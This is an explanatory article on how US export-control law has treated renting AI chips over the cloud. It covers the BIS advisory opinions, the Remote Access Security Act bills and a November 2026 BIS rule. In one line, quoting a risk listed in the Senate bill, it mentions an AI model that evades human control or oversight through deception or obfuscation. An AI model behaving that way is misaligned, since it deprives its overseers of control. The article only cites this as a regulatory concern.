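# Extending US Export-Control Law to Remote Use of AI Chips

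## Export controls on AI chips and why renting one was not an export

US export-control law restricts shipping advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but for years it did not restrict renting the same chips over a network. Lawyers call this remote access, which means using a chip or other controlled item that is located somewhere else. The House of Representatives has twice passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government require licenses for remote access. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US controls on goods and technology with both civil and military uses, used its existing powers to issue a rule restricting part of the rental business.

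Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a language model on a thousand Nvidia H100s, a data center chip from 2022. Shipping the chips to Shanghai requires a US license. Shipping them to the company's subsidiary in Malaysia does too, because the requirement depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. The company instead rents H100s that a Malaysian firm has bought and installed near Kuala Lumpur. Its engineers in Shanghai log in, upload their code and data, run the training for two months and download the finished model. On the usual reading of the rules before November 2026, this arrangement required no license as long as nobody involved knew of a weapons or military use.

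The example is invented, but the pattern is common. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) described the same gap, in which Chinese companies could not buy the chips but could rent them. The law firm Freshfields noted in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that data centers in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East had built a business selling "GPU as a service" (a GPU is the type of processor most AI runs on) to customers in places where the processors could not be sent without a license.

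### The statute and the regulations

BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorizes the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. The President has delegated this authority to BIS, which exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid.

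A great deal therefore hangs on what counts as an export. The act's definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2020), are short:

- An *item* is a commodity, software or technology. *Technology* includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.
- An *export* includes "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", in any manner. It also includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which practitioners call a deemed export.
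- A *reexport* includes shipping or transmitting the item from one foreign country to another, and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States.
- An *in-country transfer* means a change in the item's end use or end user within one foreign country.

In all of the statute's examples of export and reexport, a thing or knowledge about a thing passes to someone else. The H100s in the rental example traveled once, when the seller shipped them to Malaysia, and BIS had power over that shipment. After that the chips stayed in a rack, and the only things to cross the border were the renter's code and data going in and the renter's model coming out.

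An in-country transfer, by contrast, requires no movement of the item, only a new user or a new use. One could argue that a data center makes such a change when it gives a customer in Shanghai the use of a block of machines. Export and reexport "include" the acts on their lists, which leaves room for others, while in-country transfer "means" only what its definition lists. Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read this wording. None of the definitions mentions using an item remotely, and Congress wrote them in 2018, when the cloud industry was already large.

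The act also covers "specific activities of United States persons, wherever located", which lets the government regulate what those people do regardless of where goods go. Under the act's statement of policy, the government is to use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary.

The EAR turn the statute into a sequence of tests. The first, in Part 734, is whether an item is "subject to the EAR." According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this covers all items in the United States, US-origin items anywhere, foreign-made items with more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain foreign-made "direct products" of US technology. The direct-product test is important for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's.

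An item that is subject to the EAR does not always need a license. To find out whether it does, the exporter first looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. Other parts of the EAR determine whether items with that number need a license for a given destination or recipient, and whether a standing exception removes the need. The exporter then checks the end-use controls, which require a license based on how an item will be used, not only where it is going. The first AI chip controls, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), included an end-use control on certain items intended for a "supercomputer" in China. End-use controls usually apply only to a party with knowledge of the restricted use. The EAR defines knowledge as actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability, so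 a seller cannot avoid the controls by ignoring obvious signs of that use.

The Kuala Lumpur rental meets the early tests because the H100 is subject to the EAR and is on the list. But the later tests require an export, a reexport or a transfer. If logging in is none of these, no license is required.

### Which chips, and how the EAR measure them

AI chips are classified under 3A090, and computers and computer components that contain them under 4A090. Some products contain a controlled chip or match its performance but belong mainly under another classification, for example because they encrypt data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the first major revision of the chip rules, gave these products their own paragraphs, marked ".z", under nine other classifications. A server can therefore fall under 5A992.z and still count as an advanced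 computing item.

The revision also simplified the test for the chips themselves. It rests mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, summed over all its processing units. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. AI training consists mostly of this operation. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is processing.

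Nvidia gives a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for the fastest server version of the H100, excluding a shortcut for data with many zeros. Nvidia counts multiplication and addition as separate operations, so the MacTOPS figure is half that, about 494.5. The TPP is then 2 × 494.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a chip does not look twice as powerful when its maker quotes its 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed.

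The 2023 revision set the main threshold, in paragraph 3A090.a, at a TPP of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The paragraph also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough. BIS added this test to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many small chips.

Under the 2023 revision, BIS was to review license applications for Macau and Country Group D:5 under a presumption of denial. D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China. Applications for other destinations where a license was required got a presumption of approval, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A Shanghai company therefore could not get the presumption of approval by using a Malaysian subsidiary.

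### What a cloud customer receives

"Renting a chip" covers several kinds of service, which differ greatly in how much the customer can do. In *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, written for the Brookings Institution, John Villasenor (2011) described the cloud as access to shared and often physically dispersed computing resources, and saw that it posed new challenges for export rules.

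In the most basic kind of cloud service, called infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines. The provider supplies power, cooling, a network and a login. The customer installs its own programs, and the provider may not know what they do. The customer can train a new AI model from scratch and take it away at the end, as the Shanghai company does.

With hosted software, or software as a service, the provider runs a program on its own machines and the customer uses it remotely, for example through a browser. An engineer in Brazil might use a design program running in Germany this way. The customer can use the program and receive its results but doesn't get a copy of it.

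Access to a finished AI model is a narrower form of hosted software. The customer sends a question and gets back text, an image or code computed on the chips. The customer doesn't choose the program or, in most cases, the hardware, and never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. The classification was removed in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

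A rule against "remote access to AI chips" could in principle cover all of these, from the Shanghai training run to someone in Shanghai asking a chatbot for a recipe. BIS worked out its positions on rented machines and hosted software five years apart.

### The 2009 opinion: computing power as a service

BIS answers companies' questions in letters called advisory opinions, and it publishes some of them with the names removed. Three of these opinions dealt with cloud computing, and for years they were nearly all the official guidance on it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) observed that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing and that BIS was the only principal export agency that had issued formal guidance on it.

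The first letter, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), answered a company that had written in October 2008 with five questions about "grid" and "cloud" computing. The company said that customers stored data or ran programs on its machines over the internet, and that it could not see which applications they were running.

BIS said the service was not subject to the EAR if no controlled software or technology changed hands, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". But a provider that sent the customer controlled software to make the service work would be exporting that software. Manuals, instructions or consulting that taught the customer how to use the machines would also count as exports if they were not publicly available.

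BIS said the service could still fall under the rules on what US persons do. Section 744.6 of the EAR forbade US persons to perform, without a license, any contract or service that they knew would directly assist missile programs in certain countries or chemical and biological weapons anywhere. Because the section covered services as well as goods, it covered cloud computing. But it applied only to a provider that knew its service would be used this way, and this provider had said it could not see what its customers were doing.

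The company next asked who was the exporter of the customer's results. If those results are controlled technology, such as a weapons design, sending them abroad is an export, and someone must be responsible for it. BIS replied that the provider was not the exporter, because the main benefit went to the user. But a user outside the United States could not be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so BIS's letter left a foreign customer's output without an exporter.

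The fourth answer has received little attention and comes closest to the later problem with AI chips. A standing exception called APP allowed companies to ship certain computers abroad without a license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, "either physically or computationally". So in 2009 the EAR already restricted remote use, through a condition on shipping the machine. BIS held that this condition still applied when the machine went to a cloud provider, even though the provider's service was not itself subject to the EAR. It then made an exception for pooled systems, where a customer's work moves among many machines and nobody can tell which ones the customer is using. That reasoning fits a storage service better than a large training run, in which one customer typically holds a fixed block of chips for weeks.

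Providers also did not have to ask customers about their nationality, since the service was outside the EAR. However, BIS said that a provider who knew a user would be involved in certain missile activities should take the user's location into account. It also warned that Treasury Department sanctions might require a separate license for some destinations or persons.

### The 2011 and 2014 opinions: staff and hosted software

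Cloud companies employ foreign nationals to maintain servers that hold customers' controlled technical data. If these employees can open customers' files, the company might be releasing technology to foreign persons, which could require a deemed export license. BIS said in its letter of January 11, 2011 that the company does not need one. Latham & Watkins's *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the reasoning followed directly from the 2009 letter: the provider is not the exporter of what users keep on or download from its network, so it is not the party that needs the license.

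This protected the provider but did little for the customer who owned the files. Nixon Peabody (2011), another law firm, complained that the two letters addressed only a limited range of scenarios and left the burden of compliance on the user. The lawyer Clif Burns (2011) pointed out that ordinary internet traffic also passes through servers whose foreign administrators could read it. Some of those servers, he noted, may be abroad even when sender and receiver are both in the United States, so the same worry, taken strictly, would apply to plain email.

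The third opinion concerned programs rather than machines. A company asked about "cloud-based storefronts", where customers use a full-featured application on the seller's server and never download it. It wanted to know whether the 2009 reasoning applied, and whether foreign government customers needed a license to use encryption software this way, given that some of them would need one to receive a copy.

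The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the earlier logic. The foreign user sends data to the cloud and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software", though there might be an export of technology. With no export, there was no basis for requiring a license, even for government users. The letter also covered servers abroad. A US company could send the encryption software to a private host in most foreign countries under an existing exception, and if a foreign government then used it there, no reexport took place. The Kuala Lumpur rental had the same structure, with chips in place of software. The item was lawfully shipped to a third country, then used remotely by someone who could not have received it directly.

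Latham & Watkins credits this opinion with letting hosted software grow rapidly, because sellers did not have to treat each customer interaction as a potential export. DeButts (2014), a practitioner writing that December, saw it as completing the explanation of how these sellers could lawfully serve foreign customers.

The Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called BIS's view "literalist" and made the best objection to it, which is that a foreign user of Photoshop in the cloud uses it exactly as if it were on a local hard drive, apart perhaps from a slight lag. If the purpose of a control is to keep a capability from someone, where the program runs does not matter. The literal reading does have advantages, since it follows the wording of the rules and a company can apply it without judging how useful its service is to each customer. The difference between the two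 views mattered little for most software, but it matters a great deal for a chip whose whole value lies in what it computes.

### The 2016 encryption rule

The three letters dealt mainly with providers. In June 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed customers, this time by amending the EAR. Under section 734.18, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, a person who sends, takes or stores technology or software is not exporting it if it is unclassified, is protected by end-to-end encryption that meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or works at least as well, and is not intentionally stored in a D:5 country. Data passing through a country on the internet does not count as stored there.

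End-to-end encryption is defined strictly here: the data must stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it. An export occurs only if someone later hands over what the EAR call "access information", such as a password or a decryption key. A company can therefore back up its email to a server in Germany without first checking every message for controlled drawings.

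The 2016 rule has little to do with rented chips, although it is sometimes mentioned with the three letters as part of a single policy on the cloud. It covers technology and software in transit or in storage, whereas a training run normally has to decrypt its data on the rented machine before it can compute anything. Both the rule and the letters assume that an export takes place when a person obtains controlled information in usable form, not when a person uses somebody else's hardware.

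### What the letters left regulated

This did not exempt cloud computing from all export controls. BIS wrote the letters to particular companies about particular facts, and it ended the 2009 letter by warning that any departure from those facts "may result in different regulatory obligations". Latham & Watkins note that BIS never meant the letters to be a complete set of rules, and they cover providers' duties far more than users'.

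Several ordinary events during a rental could still require a license. If the Malaysian firm gave its Shanghai customer a copy of controlled software to run on the machines, that would be a reexport. If its engineers passed on controlled technical know-how, even over a video call, that would be a release of technology. Freshfields adds that remote access to controlled technology can itself be an export to the user's country. Unlike a customer who only uses the machine, one who logs in and reads a controlled chip design has received controlled technology, even though the server has not moved.

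US persons also faced restrictions on their activities, and these covered services of every kind. An American engineer who knowingly helped a foreign weapons program run its simulations would need a license wherever the computers were. Treasury sanctions, which also cover services, applied separately.

### Why October 2022 changed the stakes

The companies that wrote to BIS between 2008 and 2014 sold computing capacity, storage and software. They were not asking about chips controlled because of the AI models someone might train on them, since the government began controlling chips for that reason only in October 2022.

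In its 2023 revision of the controls, BIS restated its concerns that advanced models trained on these chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and that China sought the chips and supercomputing capacity to surpass the militaries of the United States and its allies. On this reasoning, the danger comes from the trained model, and the chip matters because it is used to make the model. A model trained on rented H100s in Malaysia is the same as one trained on purchased H100s in Shanghai, and the customer takes it home in either case. The stated purpose of the controls therefore applied to renting about as well as to buying, but their operative words applied only to shipments and transfers.

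BIS knew about the problem within a year. Its October 2023 revision closed several other routes to the chips by widening the list of countries and adding the headquarters test, but it did not restrict cloud access. Covington's *US Expands October 7 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) told clients that the rule put no restrictions on providers of infrastructure as a service. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) instead asked for public comments on these providers. Its first question, reproduced in a reply from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, was about customers who use them to develop large "dual-use" AI models with potential capabilities of concern. The reply, SIIA (2024), warned that overlapping regulations would weaken American firms abroad.

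The headquarters test made the treatment of rented chips stranger. Previously, one could describe the chip controls as territorial rules aimed at China. After 2023, they applied to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, so a Shanghai company needed a license to own an H100 in Kuala Lumpur but could rent ten thousand of them there without one.

In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to qualify its earlier reading. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), BIS guidance said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could trigger the EAR's end-use controls, because it could enable military-intelligence or mass-destruction uses in China and other D:5 countries. The guidance did not affect ordinary commercial rentals unless someone in the chain had knowledge of such a use. All three letters were still on the public list of BIS's *Advisory Opinions* in May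 2026.

The November 2026 rule did not withdraw them either. It requires a license for chips bound for data centers that serve large Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as "a logical extension of existing controls". The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judged that the rule materially narrows the old position on remote use but does not entirely overturn it.

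## The case for new legislation and what the Remote Access Security Act says

BIS issued the November 2026 rule under its existing powers, but members of Congress had been arguing for more than two years that it needed new ones. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2024 and again in 2025. Senators Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a narrower Senate bill with the same title in December 2025.

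### The sponsors' argument

Companies buy or rent an H100 for the same reason, to use its computing power. The bill's sponsors argue that a control on ownership fails if a customer can get that computing power without owning the chip. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" in the House debate of January 12, 2026, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

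For a customer under restrictions, renting chips can even be a better deal than smuggling them. A company that smuggles chips into China has to pay middlemen, may lose the shipment and can't count on the manufacturer for repairs. It also needs its own data center. A company that rents the same chips in Malaysia avoids these problems and can stop renting when the training run ends.

The rental gap therefore matters more as the other controls improve. Lawler told the House that export controls "are only as strong as the weakest link". Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat who led the debate for his party, said that China and Russia had worked vigorously to get around the controls, which he took as a sign that the controls were working. If BIS stops more of the smuggling, the companies that relied on smuggled chips will still need computing, and renting gives them a lawful way to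 get it. This part of the case depends on whether Chinese companies could rent more once other routes close, not on how much they rent today.

The rest of the case concerns BIS's authority. The Senate bill's announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), noted that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. Amo made the same limited claim on the House floor. Lawler went further and told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Under the senators' wording, BIS may have some power over the rental itself, but if Lawler is right, it has none.

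Their more cautious claim is enough to justify a bill. BIS told companies in 2009 and 2014 that letting a foreign customer use a computer or a program remotely was not an export. If BIS began to regulate that use under the same statute, it would have to explain the change, and a provider with billions of dollars in data centers would have a reason to sue. Congress could settle the matter by adding a few words that expressly grant the power. BIS now has the most leverage over a chip before the seller ships it, but a power over remote access would also cover chips already running in foreign data centers, including those that left the United States years ago.

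Some supporters also wanted an authority that would outlast any one president. Huizenga stressed that the bill would give it to "all administrations". Amo recalled that the Biden administration had taken steps against remote access in its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from January 2025. The Trump administration, he noted, had rescinded the rule without replacing it. Amo told the House that the Remote Access Security Act "demands that the administration act", but its text doesn't require any administration to use the power, so it would not have prevented the Trump administration from rescinding the rule without a replacement.

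Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has backed the bill from the start as an original cosponsor (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). When the House passed it, his committee applauded it as a way to restrict adversaries' remote access to technologies "including AI chips", in a statement quoted by Baker McKenzie. In June 2026 Moolenaar also introduced a lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act, with Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. Gottheimer complained that adversaries could dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy", the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

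The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed both the House and Senate versions of the Remote Access Security Act. In its view, closing the gap requires a prohibition on such access, a duty on cloud providers to identify their customers, and clear enforcement authority. The House bill directly provides only the enforcement authority. BIS would have to create the prohibition and the duty to identify customers by regulation.

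The floor debate offered little evidence about the rental business. No speaker gave a figure for how much computing Chinese companies rent or named a company that had done so. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, described a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips abroad, but only as a hypothetical. Nobody spoke against the bill. The sponsors showed that the law treats two ways of getting the same computing differently. That is a good reason to give BIS the power, but it is little help in deciding how widely BIS should use it.

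### Earlier versions and the votes

The idea dates to at least July 2023, when Representative Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the CLOUD AI Act with Lawler among the cosponsors. The bill would have barred US persons from supporting the remote use of advanced AI chips outside the United States by entities in China. It did not become law.

Lawler took a more general approach in H.R. 8152, the first Remote Access Security Act, which he introduced with Jackson and two other members on April 29, 2024. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) would have amended ECRA "to provide for control of remote access of items", regardless of the type of item. The law firm Akin Gump described the bill as a grant of authority in *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), and gave access to the computing power of controlled semiconductors through a cloud provider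 as the main example. The House passed the bill as part of a package of China bills led by Speaker Mike Johnson.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by voice vote on September 9, 2024, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, so there is no record of how each member voted. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs the next day. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

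Lawler reintroduced it as H.R. 2683 on April 7, 2025. Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0, according to his office's announcement, *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously* (2025). Nine months later, House leaders brought it to the floor under suspension of the rules, a procedure for bills with broad support that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed it 369–22 on January 12, 2026, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. The next day the Senate referred this bill to the Banking Committee too.

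### How H.R. 2683 defines remote access

Most of the bill consists of small insertions into ECRA, and nearly all of them depend on one new definition. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed in January 2026, "remote access" has six elements:

- **Item.** The customer must get access to an item under US jurisdiction. The bill has no threshold for computing power, and the item need not be on the Commerce Control List.
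- **User.** A foreign person must have the access.
- **Connection.** The access must run through a network, "including the internet or a cloud computing service".
- **Location.** The user must be somewhere other than where the item is.
- **State of mind.** The access must be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent".
- **Risk.** The Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

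The bill does not define "foreign person" and names no countries. In the EAR, the term covers foreign governments, companies not organized in the United States, and people who are not US citizens, permanent residents or protected individuals such as refugees. A London bank and a Brazilian student in Boston are therefore foreign persons, just like the Shanghai company. The student's use of a machine in Ohio could count as remote access because the bill does not require the user to be abroad. The bill would let BIS decide whether to limit its regulations to China and the few other countries the sponsors talked about.

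The state-of-mind element uses four levels of fault from American criminal law. A person acts purposefully if they mean to do something and knowingly if they are aware of doing it. They act recklessly if they ignore a known risk and negligently if they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. As drafted, these words describe the foreign person's access, which is odd because a renter is unlikely to access a thousand H100s through negligence. They make more sense for a provider that failed to check who its customer was, but the definition does not mention the provider.

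If a court did apply the words to providers, some violations would become easier to prove and others harder. Negligence is easier to prove than knowledge, the standard in most end-use controls. A Malaysian data center that never asked who owned its customer might be negligent without having knowledge in the EAR's sense. However, BIS can generally impose civil penalties for export violations without proving fault. A provider that took reasonable care but was deceived by a convincing false identity could argue that no "remote access" took place, a defense that an exporter in the same position would lack. For criminal cases, the bill keeps ECRA's requirement that prosecutors prove the defendant acted willfully.

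The scope of this power depends on the Secretary's finding. The finding concerns "the use of the item", not a particular customer or contract, so the Secretary could make a single finding covering every chip classified under 3A090. "Could pose" is also an easy standard to meet. BIS has already stated in its chip rules that models trained on these chips could help develop weapons of mass destruction, and a Secretary could rely on the same reasoning. The required finding is more likely to limit the power over ordinary software, where a serious risk would be harder to show.

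### What the bill would add to ECRA's powers and penalties

Section 1753 of ECRA, the statute's main grant of power, lists the activities the President is to control. The bill would add remote access by foreign persons to that list rather than redefine "export" to include it. BIS could then require a license for remote computing while still holding that it is not an export. Because the new controls would cover more than exports, the bill also strikes the word "export" from several references to "export controls".

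Section 1753 provides that the President "shall control" the activities on its list. But access meets the bill's definition of remote access only after the Secretary makes the finding of serious risk, and the bill does not require that finding. An administration could therefore sign the bill and never use it to control remote access.

Section 1753 also directs the President to apply controls regardless of the form of the transaction. With remote access on the list, a Shanghai company could not avoid a control by using chips owned by a joint venture or borrowed rent-free from its own subsidiary.

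Section 1754 lists the tools BIS can use. The bill would let BIS prohibit unauthorized remote access, restrict access by foreign persons on its lists and require licenses. It would also let BIS notify an individual company that it needs a license for remote access. BIS already does this for exports. In August 2022, weeks before publishing the first AI chip controls, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. With the same tool for remote access, BIS could act quickly against one data center without writing a rule for the whole industry.

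Section 1756 sets up the licensing system and includes a nonbinding statement that BIS should generally decide applications within 30 days. The bill would extend both to remote access. It does not settle whether the customer or the provider would have to apply. Some of its insertions refer to a person who "remotely accesses" an item and others to one who provides the access, so BIS could require either to apply.

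The changes to section 1760 would expose both to penalties. A willful violation of ECRA carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, so the fine on a $50 million rental contract could reach $100 million. BIS could also bar a violator from using controlled items remotely or providing remote access to them. Related changes would cover false statements made to obtain remote access and BIS's power to inspect and seize items.

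### No license requirement until BIS acts

These provisions would not themselves require anyone to get a license. Immediately after enactment, the Shanghai company could keep training on its rented H100s in Kuala Lumpur under the same rules as before. The Secretary would first have to find a serious risk, and BIS would then have to issue a regulation or notify particular companies. BIS would also have to decide which customers and services to cover, who must apply, and whether to review applications under a presumption of denial. The bill sets no deadline for these steps.

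Before BIS issued regulations, the Secretary would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee informed about the risk, how the regulations would address it, and how they might affect the US economy. The bill expressly provides that BIS does not need the committees' approval.

Descriptions of the bill often skip these steps. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), published on the morning of the House vote, said the bill would prohibit foreign entities from obtaining remote access to controlled items without a license. FDD Action said it would make cloud access subject to the same rules as a physical shipment. BIS could choose either result, but it could instead cover only the largest training runs by companies headquartered in China.

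### The Senate's narrower bill

S. 3519 has the same title and amends many of the same sections of ECRA, but it would give BIS much less room. McCormick and Wyden introduced it with Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. The main differences between H.R. 2683 and the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) are these:

| | H.R. 2683 | S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
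| Items | Anything under ECRA jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | "Foreign persons of concern", connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| User's location | Anywhere away from the item | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Risk finding | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
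| State of mind | Purposeful to negligent | No such element |
| Duration | Permanent | 10 years |
| Public report | None | Within one year |

Foreign persons of concern include the governments of the four countries, persons under their jurisdiction, and entities that are located or headquartered there or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. China here includes Hong Kong and Macau. The definition brings the headquarters test from the 2023 chip rules into the statute, so the Shanghai company could not avoid the control by renting through its Malaysian subsidiary.

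The limit to infrastructure as a service excludes most hosted software and access to finished AI models, such as through a chatbot. The Senate bill uses the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of infrastructure as a service, which covers training a model on rented H100s.

S. 3519 also gives examples of the risks its sponsors had in mind. One is training a "dual-use" AI model that does any of the following:

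- substantially lowers the barrier to designing, making or using weapons of mass destruction;
- conducts offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- evades human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The other examples are surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights, for instance with spyware, and the use of tools designed mainly for offensive cyber operations. Because "such as" introduces the list, the Secretary could also rely on a comparable risk that is not listed.

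The examples about AI training describe what a finished model does, and nobody can be sure of that when a customer signs a rental contract. A model meant for writing software may turn out to be good at finding security flaws. BIS could avoid this problem by making its finding about a class of chips, as under the House bill, and then requiring licenses for whole categories of customers. But the Senate bill requires that use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk. On a strict reading, BIS would need evidence that the risk had already appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' aim of preventing dangerous models from being trained. On a looser reading, BIS could rely on evidence from models that other companies had trained on similar chips.

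Baumgartner conflated the two bills when he spoke for H.R. 2683 in the House debate. He told members that H.R. 2683 defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from the four countries, and he gave examples close to those in S. 3519. The text that the House passed by recorded vote later that day contains none of these limits. Members who relied on his summary may have thought the power they were approving was narrower than it was.

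The Senate bill has two further checks. The authority would expire after 10 years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary would also have to hold a public roundtable with industry and then publish a report, within a year, on how the law was working and how BIS could process applications faster and reduce compliance costs. Under S. 3519, a cloud company would know from the statute which countries and which kind of service BIS could regulate, while under H.R. 2683 it would have to wait for BIS to decide.

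### The defense bill in December 2026

By early December 2026, neither version had become law. Remote-access legislation was most likely to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members often attach other bills to it.

The plan took shape over the summer. A news report that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, posted in July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), named three measures that Senate leaders intended to add:

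- the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China;
- the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after export;
- the MATCH Act, which concerns the equipment for making chips.

The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. The Chinese government objected to the plan anyway (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The defense bill moved slowly. On June 30 the House voted down the terms for debating its version, 198–224, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed a version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two.

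On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the defense bill. This was the first time he had signaled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His position mattered for remote access because both H.R. 2683 and S. 3519 had gone to his committee. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and needed only Scott's approval.

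Faisal also reported that the AI Overwatch Act now targeted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, and that McCormick supported this language. Because McCormick is the lead sponsor of S. 3519, the defense bill may include some of S. 3519's substance without its title. But leaders had not released the final text as of December 4, so it was unclear how much of S. 3519 they had included.

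In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) described a version of the AI Overwatch Act that dealt with remote access only as a condition on chip sales. Before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department would have had to certify to Congress that the exports would not facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties. That kind of provision would not affect H100s already in Kuala Lumpur, whereas language from S. 3519 would let BIS require a license for their use.

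Provisions can also drop out of a defense bill late. Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied against including another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, in the previous year's NDAA. If the remote-access language were also dropped, the Senate would have until the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, to pass either version of the Remote Access Security Act. After that, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

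## The case for using existing powers and what the November 2026 rule requires

On November 16, 2026, with the defense bill still unfinished in Congress, BIS filed an interim final rule that relies on its existing powers. The rule requires a license to deliver AI chips to a data center that will rent a large amount of computing to companies from China or other D:5 countries. A data center also needs a license if it starts renting to such companies with chips it already has. The rule does not make logging in to a rented chip an export.

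### Controlling the chip to control the service

Under this approach BIS can restrict a rental business without regulating rentals directly. The Malaysian firm in the Kuala Lumpur example may have no American staff or US assets, so BIS might struggle to collect a fine from it. But the firm cannot do business without chips, and BIS can punish the company that sells them. If the seller is barred from delivering H100s for a large Chinese customer's use, the Malaysian firm has to get a license, find other customers or do without the chips.

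BIS's claim that the rule is a "logical extension" refers to the 2023 headquarters test, which requires a license for chips going to the Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary. The November 2026 rule applies the same test to the customers of the company that receives the chips. The purpose is the same, but sellers now need to know whom their buyers serve as well as who owns them.

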